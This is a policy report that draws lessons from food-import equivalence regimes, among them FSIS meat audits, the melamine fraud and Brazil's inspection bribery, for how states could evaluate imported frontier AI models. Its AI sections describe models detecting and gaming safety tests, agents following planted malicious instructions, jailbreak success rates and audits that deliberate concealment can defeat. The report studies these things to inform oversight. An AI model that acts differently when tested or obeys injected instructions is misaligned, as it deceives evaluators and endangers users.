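American slaughterhouses treat beef carcasses with antimicrobial washes to kill dangerous strains of *E. coli*, but some countries forbid these washes. The US meat inspection agency, FSIS, accepted one exporting country's system without them, according to its *Guideline for Countries on the Food Safety and Inspection Service's Equivalence Process* (2016). That country relied on cleaner handling of the carcass and rigorous sampling, and it kept sending its test results to FSIS, so the agency could compare results even though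 the methods differed.

Lawyers disagree about how safe a foreign system must be before an importer has to accept it. Suppose an importer aims for no more than one illness per million servings, but food from its own slaughterhouses causes ten. On one reading of a WTO ruling about Australian salmon imports, the importer can reject a foreign system that also results in ten. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, argue that ten should be enough, because otherwise an importer could use a goal it never meets to keep foreign food out.

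States seldom grant recognition. Delev and Greaves Siew count only 36 decisions since 1995. They blame a lack of trust between regulators and the structure of the treaty, which in effect lets an importer refuse until the exporter has proved its case. Wearne and colleagues also point to distrust, and to governments that use food standards to hide protectionism. The arrangements that have lasted are therefore a small and carefully chosen group, and they provide little evidence of what would happen if importers trusted every exporter.

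### How the United States checks a meat exporter

A country that wants to sell meat to the United States for the first time fills in a long questionnaire about its laws, inspectors, sanitation and testing, and sends supporting documents. If FSIS finds them satisfactory, its auditors visit ministries, laboratories and slaughterhouses in the country to see whether the system works as described. FSIS then publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule. The country can certify individual plants for export only after the final rule is issued.

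FSIS's *Verifying the Ongoing Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems* sets out how the agency re-checks its decision:

- Every year, the country updates its answers and its list of plants, and sends the previous year's test results for chemicals and microbes.
- At least once every three years, American auditors go back.
- At the border, FSIS inspects every shipment again. It checks all the certificates but takes laboratory samples from only some shipments, and from more of them when a country is newly recognised.

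On a visit, the FSIS auditor meets the foreign officials at the end of each day to compare what they saw. This tests the inspectors as well as the plant. If the auditor notices a dirty conveyor belt that the local inspector missed, every plant that inspector covers may have similar problems. But FSIS sends the itinerary 35 days ahead, so the plants have time to prepare.

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) used to audit every exporting country yearly. In 2011 it began to vary the interval from one to three years according to each country's performance. Chris Waldrop of the Consumer Federation of America objected in Food Safety News (2013) that the agency still needed to visit regularly to verify what countries reported about themselves.

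FSIS then failed to keep to the lighter schedule. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Food Safety and Inspection Service's Equivalency Assessments of Exporting Countries*, from September 2017, covers 31 recognised countries. Twenty-four had the lowest of three ratings, which called for yearly audits, but none received yearly audits in the financial years 2012 to 2015. FSIS audited only three of the seven countries with the middle rating as often as it should have. It also took a year and a half to publish one audit report, and its rules generally prevented a return visit until a year after publication.

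The inspector general found no danger to public health and called the process for first-time decisions robust. FSIS evidently found it easier to examine a country thoroughly once than to keep examining it. Brazil was one of the 24 countries.

### New Zealand's lasting agreements

In December 1996, the European Union and New Zealand signed an agreement on trade in animals and animal products. According to the NZ Herald, it operated provisionally for six years before taking full effect. Europe was the largest market for New Zealand's farm exports, so New Zealand had a strong reason to keep its inspectors honest.

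Under the text published by the European Community (1997), recognition depends on an assessment of the other side's laws and control programmes, its food authority's powers and resources, and how well that authority performs in practice. The two sides made these assessments product by product, and an annex listed which products they had accepted and which still needed work. Each side kept the right to audit the other's system, make on-the-spot checks and inspect goods at its border. Each must report a significant change in listed animal diseases within 24 hours. In an emergency, either side can restrict imports before discussing it with the other.

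The EU reduced its border checks slowly. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/1084* (2015) approved a cut in physical checks on animal products for human consumption from 2 to 1 per cent, citing the "high level of performance and reliability" of the trade. By then the EU had 18 years of experience under the agreement, including results from its own checks. It would have had much less evidence for the decision if it had stopped checking in 1997.

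The agreement has also needed a lot of maintenance. When New Zealand let meat companies take over some quality inspection from officials in 2012, the EU evaluated the new system before confirming that it was still equivalent. New Zealand sent the EU three dossiers on how it tests shellfish for toxins, in 2003, 2006 and 2010. Meetings on the changes approved in 2015 began in March 2009, a pace that is tolerable for lamb because the product changes little over decades.

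MFAT's *Minutes of the EU NZ FTA SPS Committee* (2025) record that, at a meeting in February 2025, the EU and New Zealand attributed the agreement's success partly to relationships built over many years. Both had an interest in saying so, but Britain also thought the model worth keeping and signed its own agreement with New Zealand in 2019, which took effect in January 2021 (UK Government's *Agreement on Sanitary Measures Applicable to Trade in Live Animals* (2024)).

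The FDA has a similar programme, called systems recognition, for some of the food it oversees. It signed arrangements with New Zealand in 2012, Canada in 2016 and Australia in 2017. The FDA's *Systems Recognition (Food)* explains that each side first assesses the other, using a ten-part questionnaire and then visits to offices, laboratories and factories. The two sides meet every year and repeat the assessment every five years. American companies that import covered foods can then skip some checks on suppliers in good standing, and the FDA can send its inspectors to riskier places. All three arrangements exclude infant formula.

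The programme began in 2010 and has only three partners. All three are rich countries that American officials had long worked with, and the arrangement with Australia cites "existing knowledge, confidence and experience" as well as the formal assessment (FDA's *Food Safety Systems Recognition Arrangement*). A newcomer would lack that history, even if it had excellent laboratories. American regulators also keep reviewing trusted partners. FSIS, which runs its own checks on meat, audited New Zealand in person in 2018 (FSIS's *Final Report of an Audit Conducted in New Zealand* (2019)) and says it did so remotely in 2022.

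### Melamine in Chinese milk

Dairies often estimate the protein in milk by measuring nitrogen, because nitrogen makes up a fairly constant share of protein. Laboratories multiply the amount of nitrogen by 6.38. IRGC's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010) explains that melamine, an industrial chemical for making plastics, is about 67 per cent nitrogen by mass. Each gram of melamine in milk therefore counts as about 4.3 grams of protein.

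Suppose a dealer adds 20 litres of water to 100 litres of milk that has 32 grams of protein per litre. The protein falls to about 27 grams per litre, and the buyer would notice. Adding about 150 grams of melamine supplies the 640 grams of apparent protein needed to bring the reading back to 32, so the dealer can sell the 20 litres of water at the price of milk.

*The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) reports that people added melamine to milk at the stations where farmers brought it. Parents began complaining to the dairy company Sanlu about its infant formula in December 2007. The Chinese government had exempted Sanlu's products from routine inspection because of their good record. Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company that owned 43 per cent of Sanlu, learned of the contamination on 2 August 2008 and pressed for a public recall, but local officials resisted. New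 Zealand's government raised the matter with Beijing in early September. WHO and FAO heard of it on 11 September, according to FAO's *Melamine milk crisis*. Melamine damaged the kidneys of about 294,000 children in China. 51,900 of them needed hospital treatment, and at least six died.

Contaminated products reached at least 47 countries. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2008) reported that Singapore and Hong Kong had found melamine in Chinese dairy products by 22 September. The EU banned Chinese foods for young children that contained milk, and ordered tests on other Chinese foods that were more than 15 per cent milk. In November the FDA began holding all Chinese milk products until the importer could show they were clean. Some governments did nothing. China's dairy exports in October were 92 per cent lower than a year earlier (RTTNews' *Chinese health authorities release official milk scandal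 numbers*), so honest Chinese dairies lost sales too.

Taking more samples would not have helped importers keep out watered milk containing melamine. The sampling formula for border checks assumes that the test detects any bad unit sampled, but this milk passed the nitrogen test every time. Laboratories found the melamine within days once they knew to look for it.

They had already been warned in 2007, when American investigators traced the deaths of cats and dogs to melamine that sellers had added to Chinese wheat gluten for the same reason. The FDA restricted Chinese vegetable proteins but not milk, although buyers judged milk by the same test. An importer that learns of one fraud should ask which other goods the same method would work on.

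### Bribery in Brazil's meat inspection

On 17 March 2017 Brazil's federal police announced an investigation called Operation Weak Flesh. They accused agriculture ministry inspectors of taking bribes to certify meat without examining it or to overlook violations. The case had begun with a complaint from a ministry inspector. It involved 21 plants, some belonging to JBS and BRF, two of the world's largest meat companies. The ministry suspended 33 officials.

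The 21 plants were fewer than one in 200 of those under federal inspection. Some of the early allegations were also weak. The police suggested that BRF had mixed cardboard into its meat, but the company said the recorded conversation was about packaging. At first, importers could not tell how widespread the corruption was, because the certificates they normally relied on came from the ministry under investigation. On one day that month, Brazil exported $74,000 worth of meat, compared with a normal daily average of about $63 million.

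China suspended imports on 20 March and reopened its market five days later to all but the 21 plants. It can't have inspected many Brazilian slaughterhouses in that time, so it largely accepted Brazil's account of the extent of the problem. The EU barred the implicated plants that had been supplying it and increased its checks on the others.

None of the 21 plants had shipped meat to the United States, but FSIS began fully inspecting every Brazilian shipment. By June it had refused 11 per cent of Brazil's fresh beef, compared with about 1 per cent of shipments from the rest of the world. On 22 June the United States suspended imports of Brazilian fresh beef, which it had first allowed only in August 2016, and it did not lift the suspension until February 2020.

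The refusals show that FSIS could assess the meat itself when it no longer trusted the certificates, and that it then found problems the police had not alleged. They aren't evidence of bribery. Brazil said that many of the defects were abscesses caused by a cattle vaccine. The two refusal rates are not strictly comparable, because FSIS was inspecting Brazilian meat more closely than any other country's.

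More frequent audits would probably not have exposed the bribes. The missed audits that the inspector general identified dated from before the United States admitted Brazilian fresh beef. Corrupt inspectors also sign the same forms as honest ones. An auditor can catch carelessness by comparing notes with local officials, but those officials have good reason to hide a crime. Regularly testing samples at the border is a better protection because the results don't depend on the honesty of anyone in the exporting country.

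Trust in Brazil's controls was slow to return. In 2018 Brazilian police accused BRF and several laboratories of falsifying *Salmonella* results, and the EU removed 20 Brazilian plants from its approved list. EU auditors went back to Brazil in October 2025 to follow up on earlier recommendations about drug and pesticide residues, a separate matter from the bribes (European Commission, *Final Report of an Audit of Brazil*, 2026).

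### Safety studies that companies pay for

Importers rely on exporters' data long before food is shipped. A company that wants to sell a new pesticide or food additive must supply the safety studies and pay for them. Governments prefer this to spending public money on testing a private product. A country that copies Codex limits relies on the same company data without seeing it.

In 1976, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had invented results in studies of drugs and pesticides. Governments responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which cover record-keeping, equipment and laboratory inspections. In 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept safety data from one another's laboratories that follow these rules. This is probably the most successful mutual recognition agreement in the field,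 and it spares companies from repeating animal tests in every country. The rules make it harder to invent results, but they don't stop a company from designing a study that is unlikely to find harm, or from leaving a study with unwelcome results out of its application.

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, made these weaknesses a political issue in Europe. In March 2015 the WHO's cancer research agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to be. The two agencies had asked somewhat different questions. The cancer agency assessed both glyphosate and the weedkillers sold containing it, using publicly available research. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and also used unpublished company studies. Outside scientists couldn't settle the disagreement because they couldn't read those studies.

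When Monsanto and other manufacturers of the weedkiller glyphosate applied together to renew its EU approval, Germany's risk assessment institute wrote the first draft of the EU's assessment. In 2019 two researchers commissioned by members of the European Parliament reported that the institute had copied about half of the text in its chapters on published health studies from the manufacturers' application. The institute replied that it had checked the passages and agreed with them. That may be true, but readers could not tell the institute's judgement from the manufacturers'.

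EFSA may still have been right about cancer. A US government study of more than 50,000 people licensed to apply pesticides, published in 2018, found no significant link between glyphosate and cancer overall. The EU renewed glyphosate's approval in 2017 and again in 2023, this time until December 2033. The dispute shows that even a correct verdict is hard to defend when the public cannot examine the evidence.

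In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition that asked, among other things, for approvals to rest on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The EU didn't go that far. Its reform, Regulation 2019/1381, has applied since 27 March 2021 and leaves companies to pay for most studies, but it makes three changes:

- A company must notify EFSA of a study before it begins, and so must a laboratory in the EU that carries it out. EFSA can later compare the list of studies with the application. If one is missing without a good reason, the application is invalid.
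- EFSA publishes the studies when it accepts an application, apart from confidential details, so that other scientists can examine them during the assessment.
- Where there is serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a verification study at public expense.

Companies sometimes withhold studies from regulators. In 2023 the Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén compared the studies submitted in Europe and the United States on whether pesticides harm the developing brain. Of 35 such studies that companies had given the American authorities, nine had not reached the European authorities when they assessed the same pesticides. Two regulators can discover a missing study without a laboratory by comparing lists of the studies they have received.

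The new notification rule makes this kind of omission riskier, but it has gaps. It covers studies commissioned to support an application in the EU, so a company could argue that it need not report one commissioned for another market. A laboratory outside the EU has to report studies only if its country has agreed to this, and where the country hasn't, EFSA has only the company's word. The power to order verification studies is reserved for exceptional cases, so it does little to discourage poorly designed studies in ordinary cases.

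It is too early to judge the reform by its effect on safety decisions. The law required the Commission to evaluate EFSA's performance by March 2026, including the workload created by a new duty to advise applicants. But a cancer test in rats takes about two years before anyone writes up the results, and the assessment takes longer still, so few studies notified since 2021 could have gone through the whole process by that deadline. The new rules did not cover glyphosate itself, because its makers submitted their latest application in 2020.

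### Do weak importers gain from strong ones?

The EU and the United States often do the checking for countries with few inspectors. If a slaughterhouse installs better refrigeration to satisfy American auditors, everyone who buys its meat benefits. The EU publishes its audits of exporting countries, and any government can read them for free. FSIS considers the EU's findings when it plans its own visits, so they are useful even to a strong importer. After the melamine scandal, Codex agreed on limits of 1 milligram per kilogram in powdered infant formula and 2.5 in most other food (Fox News' *UN food safety meeting sets limit amount of melamine in food*). The limit for formula matched the American one, and a poor country could copy it without doing any research.

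But producers don't always make the same product for every market. In November 2025, EU auditors found China's official controls on poultry and rabbit meat for Europe inadequate, partly because plants did not properly separate products meant for the EU from other products (Agence Europe's *EU criticises Chinese controls on poultry and rabbit meat*). The EU presumably requires this separation because the other products may meet a lower standard. Buyers outside the EU get only the standards their own governments insist on.

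During the melamine scandal, Chinese authorities identified two companies that had exported contaminated infant formula to Bangladesh, Burundi, Gabon, Myanmar and Yemen. No Chinese manufacturer had met the requirements to sell infant formula in the United States. Those requirements protected American babies, but companies could still export the formula to countries that had no such rules or could not enforce them.

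Trade figures also suggest that food moves away from strict importers. The economists Jason Grant and Sven Anders found in 2011 that American refusals of seafood led exporters to sell more elsewhere. The diverted seafood wasn't necessarily unsafe, since exporters may also send safe seafood to countries that require less paperwork. The importing government would have to test it to find out.

Private standards have the same limited reach. Large supermarkets require their suppliers to hold safety certificates, and five or six standards now cover most of the world's more than 100,000 certified food factories. Henson observes in *Lessons from Private Food Safety Standards as a Governance Mechanism* that where such systems exist in poorer countries, they tend to serve exports. A Kenyan farm may follow a British supermarket's rules for the green beans it exports, while nobody inspects the vegetables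 it sells in Nairobi.

Whether a weak importer benefits therefore depends on how the producer meets the strong importer's demands. A cleaner factory or a safer recipe helps every customer. But if the producer just sorts its output and sends the best batches to Europe, other customers are no better off and may be worse off. Published warnings help in both cases, but only if someone in the importing country reads them and can stop a shipment.

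### When reliance held up

Supermarkets learned some of the same lessons as governments. According to Henson, British retailers at first let suppliers vouch for themselves or hire their own consultants. A 1990 law then required retailers to show that they had taken active care, so they sent their own inspectors. Because this was expensive, they moved to shared standards checked by independent auditors. An industry body, the Global Food Safety Initiative, later tried to persuade them to treat the main standards as equivalent. Some retailers lost confidence when it extended this to government-owned standards, such as China's, and to schemes that did not separate writing the standard from certifying factories. They now ask for particular certificates or add their own requirements, which they can do because suppliers need their business.

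Importers' own checks found weak controls on Chinese poultry and defects in Brazilian beef, but they did not uncover the melamine fraud, the bribery or the missing pesticide studies. Children's illnesses and a foreign shareholder exposed the melamine, a Brazilian inspector reported the bribes, and two academics found the missing studies by comparing pesticide files. An importer that relies on others therefore needs sources of information besides the exporting government, and some protection for people who report problems. It also needs enough laboratories and inspectors to investigate warnings. FSIS had enough of both in 2017, but many countries that received Chinese dairy products in 2008 did not.

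Relying on exporters' data and inspectors worked best when the importer had tested the exporter's system before trusting it, kept sampling the goods afterwards, and could stop buying if the results got worse. The importer had to test the samples for the danger itself, because a proxy measure can be faked. The exporter also had to stand to lose more from a scandal than it could gain by hiding one. New Zealand met this condition because it depended on selling food to Europe. A small, poor country that buys from a large exporter can't offer that incentive, and is also the least able to do the testing.

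## Which arrangements would let an importer reach its own verdict?

### Where the food comparison breaks down

An AI importer has far fewer substitutes than a beef importer, which can buy Australian beef if it loses confidence in Brazilian beef. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that international rules for frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten companies. If a state bans one of them, its ministries may end up with a weaker model or another model from the same exporting country.

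Two laboratories that measure melamine in the same milk powder should get about the same number, and both can compare it with the Codex limit. AI testers have no comparable reference method. CAISI (2026) notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token limits. Even an agreed score would not show whether a model is safe enough, because middle powers rarely define what passing a test means, as Schwab and colleagues found.

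AI systems also change too fast for the procedures that food importers use. The EU and New Zealand could spend six years discussing border checks because lamb didn't change in that time. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in twelve weeks. A developer can also change the filters, tools or instructions around a model without changing the model, so *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

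Unlike beef, an AI model may behave differently in a test than in use, and an importer that holds the model's weights still has this problem. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that one scenario was probably fictional.

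Finally, an importer can make inspection a condition of entry for food because exporters want to sell. Threatening to refuse entry doesn't work once the exporting country has stopped supply, as the US did in June 2026 when its government cut off foreign users of two AI models on its own initiative.

### What carries over

Sampling is a poor way to find rare faults in either milk or AI models, so an importer of either learns more from checking how the producer works. A developer's working methods also change more slowly than its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends deep periodic reviews of governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of anything that changes daily. An importer's assessment of how a developer tests its models and decides whether to release them could perhaps stay valid for a year, while its score for a particular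 model might be out of date in a month.

The American meat inspectors kept taking samples from countries they had already approved. An importer can similarly monitor a hosted model by sending it the same few hundred questions every week and comparing the answers statistically. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors develop such statistical signatures to confirm that the model they examined is the one on sale. If the signature changes, the importer knows that its earlier results may no longer apply, though the model hasn't necessarily become more dangerous.

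A safety test can rely on a misleading proxy, as the nitrogen test for milk does. Refusals are easy to count, but a model that refuses a blunt request may comply with a cleverly worded one.

### Eight arrangements compared

The table sets eight arrangements against the five conditions of evaluative independence.

| Arrangement | Access that others can't withdraw | Skill to design and run tests | Means to check the evidence | Freedom to publish | Power to act |
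|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reports | No | None gained | Very little | Only about public material | No |
| Exporting state's tests | No | None gained | Only for open models | Only about public material | No |
| Recognition among importers | No better than the partner's | Shared | Yes, if each re-runs samples | By agreement | No |
| Regional institute | More bargaining power, but no right | Pooled | As far as its access allows | If its charter guarantees it | If members act together |
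| Accredited auditors | By contract, which the exporting state can override | Hired | Mostly for the auditor, not the importer | Limited by confidentiality | Through purchasing rules |
| International expert body | No | Methods to copy | Little | Yes | Standards to copy into law |
| Legal right of access | Yes, while the developer sells there | Must be recruited | Yes | Limited by business secrets | Yes |
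| Open weights held locally | Yes, for copies already downloaded | Must be recruited | Tests yes, training no | Yes | Little |

No arrangement meets all five conditions, so importers will have to combine several. A legal right of access comes closest, but a developer can leave a small market. The EU's AI Office has that right but limited experience designing tests. Adan and colleagues class its part in the joint exercises as "execution without design" because it ran tests that others wrote.

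Open weights are the best starting point for almost every importer. Critics object that open models lag behind the best closed ones. The lag matters less to a state that mainly fears criminals, since a criminal can remove an open model's safeguards and run it unobserved.

### Developers' own reports

Few people advocate relying on the developer, because that is the default when a state does nothing. The approach has some merit, since a developer knows its model better than anyone and starts testing months before outsiders can. But many developers publish very little. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Researchers could match a published safety result to only 31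 of the models, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run tests privately, but an importer can't use those results unless the companies share them.

An accurate report can also mislead. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report on V4 Pro, the model roughly equalled American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose nine benchmarks before seeing any results, including two that are not public, and found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI also repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and confirmed the result. The findings therefore probably differed because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests, not because DeepSeek invented its figures.

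Europe's pesticide reform suggests requiring AI developers to register each safety test before running it, so that outsiders could see which results were never reported. A cheaper first step would be for importers to compare the documents that a developer gives to different governments, which is how two researchers discovered that pesticide studies were missing.

### Tests by a rival exporter

An importer may prefer to rely on tests that another government has already done. CAISI has published several assessments of Chinese models, as President Trump's AI Action Plan requires. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. When the testers used a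 common jailbreak (a way of getting round safeguards), the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

A ministry choosing a model for its help desk would want to know this, but it should also consider that the government testing the Chinese models wants other countries to buy American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, calls their open release a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and the report's first recommendation is to "Build the American Alternative".

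CAISI's measurements are more trustworthy than this might suggest. It ranked V4 Pro using a method from school examinations. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1+*e*^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then converts ability into points, with every extra 200 points tripling the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, each with a margin of error of 28. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's hacking score is less reliable because CAISI estimated it from only some of the tasks.

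Some of the findings also favour the Chinese models. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI puts the overall gap at eight months, and outside estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For hacking alone, UK AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months.

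The bigger problem for an importer is that an exporting state designs its tests around its own concerns. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it measured how often the answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. They did so about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and very rarely in Spanish and Arabic. Brazil would need the figure for Portuguese. It might also want to know whether American models favour American positions, but CAISI's instructions on foreign influence cover only adversaries' systems.

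An importer can check CAISI's claims about Chinese models because it can download the weights. One of the hacking tests uses 285 puzzles from a public platform, so another institute could assemble a similar set. One attempt at each puzzle would cost about $1,000 at DeepSeek's output price, even if every attempt used its full allowance of a million tokens. The importer cannot do the same for American agencies' reports on unreleased American models. An exporting state's tests are most useful to others when they cover a rival's open models, because the exporter has a strong incentive to look for faults and anyone can test whether those faults are real.

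### Recognition among importers

Importers might trust each other more than they trust the United States or China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), in which Qiao and colleagues scored 24 countries' readiness, recommends starting with joint evaluations, then gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. So far the international network of institutes has run joint exercises and agreed on good methods, but its members have not agreed to accept one another's findings.

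When one institute recognises another's test result, it adds evidence only if it could have reached a different answer. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous skill. Institute A runs a test that misses the skill 30 per cent of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. The test finds nothing, so the chance falls to 0.06/0.86, or about 7 per cent. Institute B can't run the test but recognises A's result. B would have done so whether A was right or wrong, so the chance stays at about 7 per cent, however many other institutes do the same.

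If B runs its own test with the same miss rate, and the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, a second clean result lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If B instead repeats A's test, and the same design flaw makes both runs miss the skill, the chance stays near 7 per cent.

B can check A's results by re-running a random sample of the tasks. Suppose A reports scores on a suite of 96 hacking tasks, and a broken tool has made the model fail ten tasks that it would otherwise nearly always solve. If B re-runs 25 tasks, the chance of missing all ten faulty ones is C(86,25)/C(96,25), or about 4 per cent. At five attempts per task and $15 per attempt, the check costs less than $2,000. With only three faulty tasks, B's chance of finding at least one drops to 60 per cent. B must choose the tasks itself, after A has committed to its results, and should add a few tasks of its own to catch flaws in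 the design. Food importers used a similar approach when they accepted a foreign certificate but still sampled the shipment.

For a closed model, B also needs the developer to give it access, if only for a day or two. Secrecy is another obstacle. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists commercially sensitive findings, national security and differing legal mandates among the barriers to sharing. Partners can avoid most of these by starting with open models. Software can help with the rest. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried PySyft, which protects both sides' material during an evaluation, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

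Importing states should recognise each other's measurements but reach their own verdicts. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, point out that one country may classify a system as low risk while another classifies it as high risk. They propose a standard, machine-readable label that accompanies each system. Their core measures are bias, energy use and data origin, none of which would help a hospital assess the risk of hacking. But a label that recorded the model version, the number of attempts, the token limit and the safeguards in force would help one institute repeat another's test.

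### A shared regional institute

If ten states each built a twelve-person testing team, they would together spend about $57 million a year, at the prices assumed for the hypothetical national teams. Sharing a team of 25 would cost each state about $1 million, and they would have to build each test network only once. *AI Safety Institutes* suggests that countries could divide the work by region or theme. The EU's AI Office, which acts for 27 countries, is the clearest existing example of pooling.

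Joint testing risks teaching only the host country to test, while the others supply translations. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led the joint exercises also ran the models. In their twelve African projects, evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the computers, money and model access were never more than partly independent. The researchers count free computing from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw it.

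A regional institute's charter could deal with much of this. Members would pay dues instead of relying on a cloud company's credits, and staff from every member would take turns running tests. Each state would keep copies of the tasks and software and could re-run any test and publish the result. Members could still disagree about how much risk to accept. Their combined buying power might get the institute better access to closed models, but the US government could cut off that access as easily as it cut off Britain's.

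### Accredited auditors

An importer could also rely on a professional auditor that has inside access to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposes private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to keep enough specialists. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and gives very rough cost estimates.

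| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Skills that need expert elicitation; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, test logs and decision records; staff in several departments | Faults in whatever it did not sample; hidden training; skilled fraud |
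| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, and any system or decision it asks about | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of the company's own tests and can detect whether the company reported only its best results. An importer should therefore treat AAL-2 as the minimum for any claim it depends on. The paper describes METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR's current access to Anthropic probably comes close to AAL-2. The paper forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 would be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but these last two only if large investments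 began soon.

Auditors in other industries have failed when they depended on the companies they checked. The paper cites Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed huge frauds. It recommends a supervisory body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the developer. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market they propose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service certify British firms for work on critical infrastructure. An importer could do the same, provided it employed people who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

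Even an honest audit doesn't necessarily let an importer reach its own verdict, because developers may show the full report only to their boards and certain regulators and publish just a summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see, so a Kenyan member of an audit team might be excluded from the most important part of the audit. Importers would gain more if they paid for an audit jointly, chose the questions, placed their own staff on the team and received the full report. The developer would have to agree, but large buyers could make these terms a condition of their contracts.

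The importer must also know exactly what the auditor examined. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that each finding apply only to a defined service under stated conditions, not to a developer or a family of models. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A hospital could write the same rule into its contract, requiring the supplier to have each new model version tested.

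### An international expert body

Poor countries can copy safe limits for food because FAO and WHO pay for joint committees of scientists. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar Commission on Frontier AI to establish what scientists know about the risks, and a separate organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Belfield goes further and proposes an international agency that would grow out of the network of safety institutes and eventually inspect data centres. A linked treaty would bar states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. That would press governments to join, but it could also deprive a poor state of the hardware it needs to test open models.

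By late 2026, most existing arrangements were forums for discussion. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) records that the UN General Assembly has adopted terms for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. It also argues for a UN-centred system and notes China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but none of these bodies or proposals gives experts access to a closed model.

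Ho and colleagues themselves expected trouble from politics, limited scientific knowledge and the pace of AI development. Membership is a particular difficulty. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares a group of like-minded, mostly rich countries with one open to all. It rates the small group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and the open group the opposite. It recommends the small group for setting safety thresholds, which would leave most importers with limits they did not help choose, as many have found with the Codex food standards. It also notes that the main international standards organisations typically revise a standard every five years, long after the models it was written for would have been replaced.

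The body could avoid most of the speed problem by judging tests instead of models. It could set standards for what a hacking report must disclose, which kinds of evidence support a claim that a model lacks a skill, and what level of skill should trigger precautions. These standards would last longer than a verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra, though the test tasks would need to be replaced regularly.

It could also publish agreed scores for an open-weight model that new institutes could use to check their own testing, as food laboratories check their instruments on samples with known contents. The experts could produce all of this from open models, without asking the US or Chinese government for anything.

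### What two importers could assemble

The illustrative budgets below are for a middle-income state like Brazil, which already has an institute, and a small low-income state like Malawi, which has none. They use the same prices as the budgets for the hypothetical national teams, except that staff in the small state are paid $40,000 each.

| Yearly spending | Middle-income state | Small low-income state |
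|---|---|---|
| Core team | Twelve testers, secure premises, hardware and one new test network: $5.7m | Four people: $160,000 |
| Extra computing | Included above | Eight rented processors for 1,000 hours, plus model use: $40,000 |
| Local knowledge | Doctors, bankers and linguists to write and grade tests: $0.3m | Part-time graders and reviewers: $50,000 |
| Checks on partners | Re-running samples of their results: $0.1m | None |
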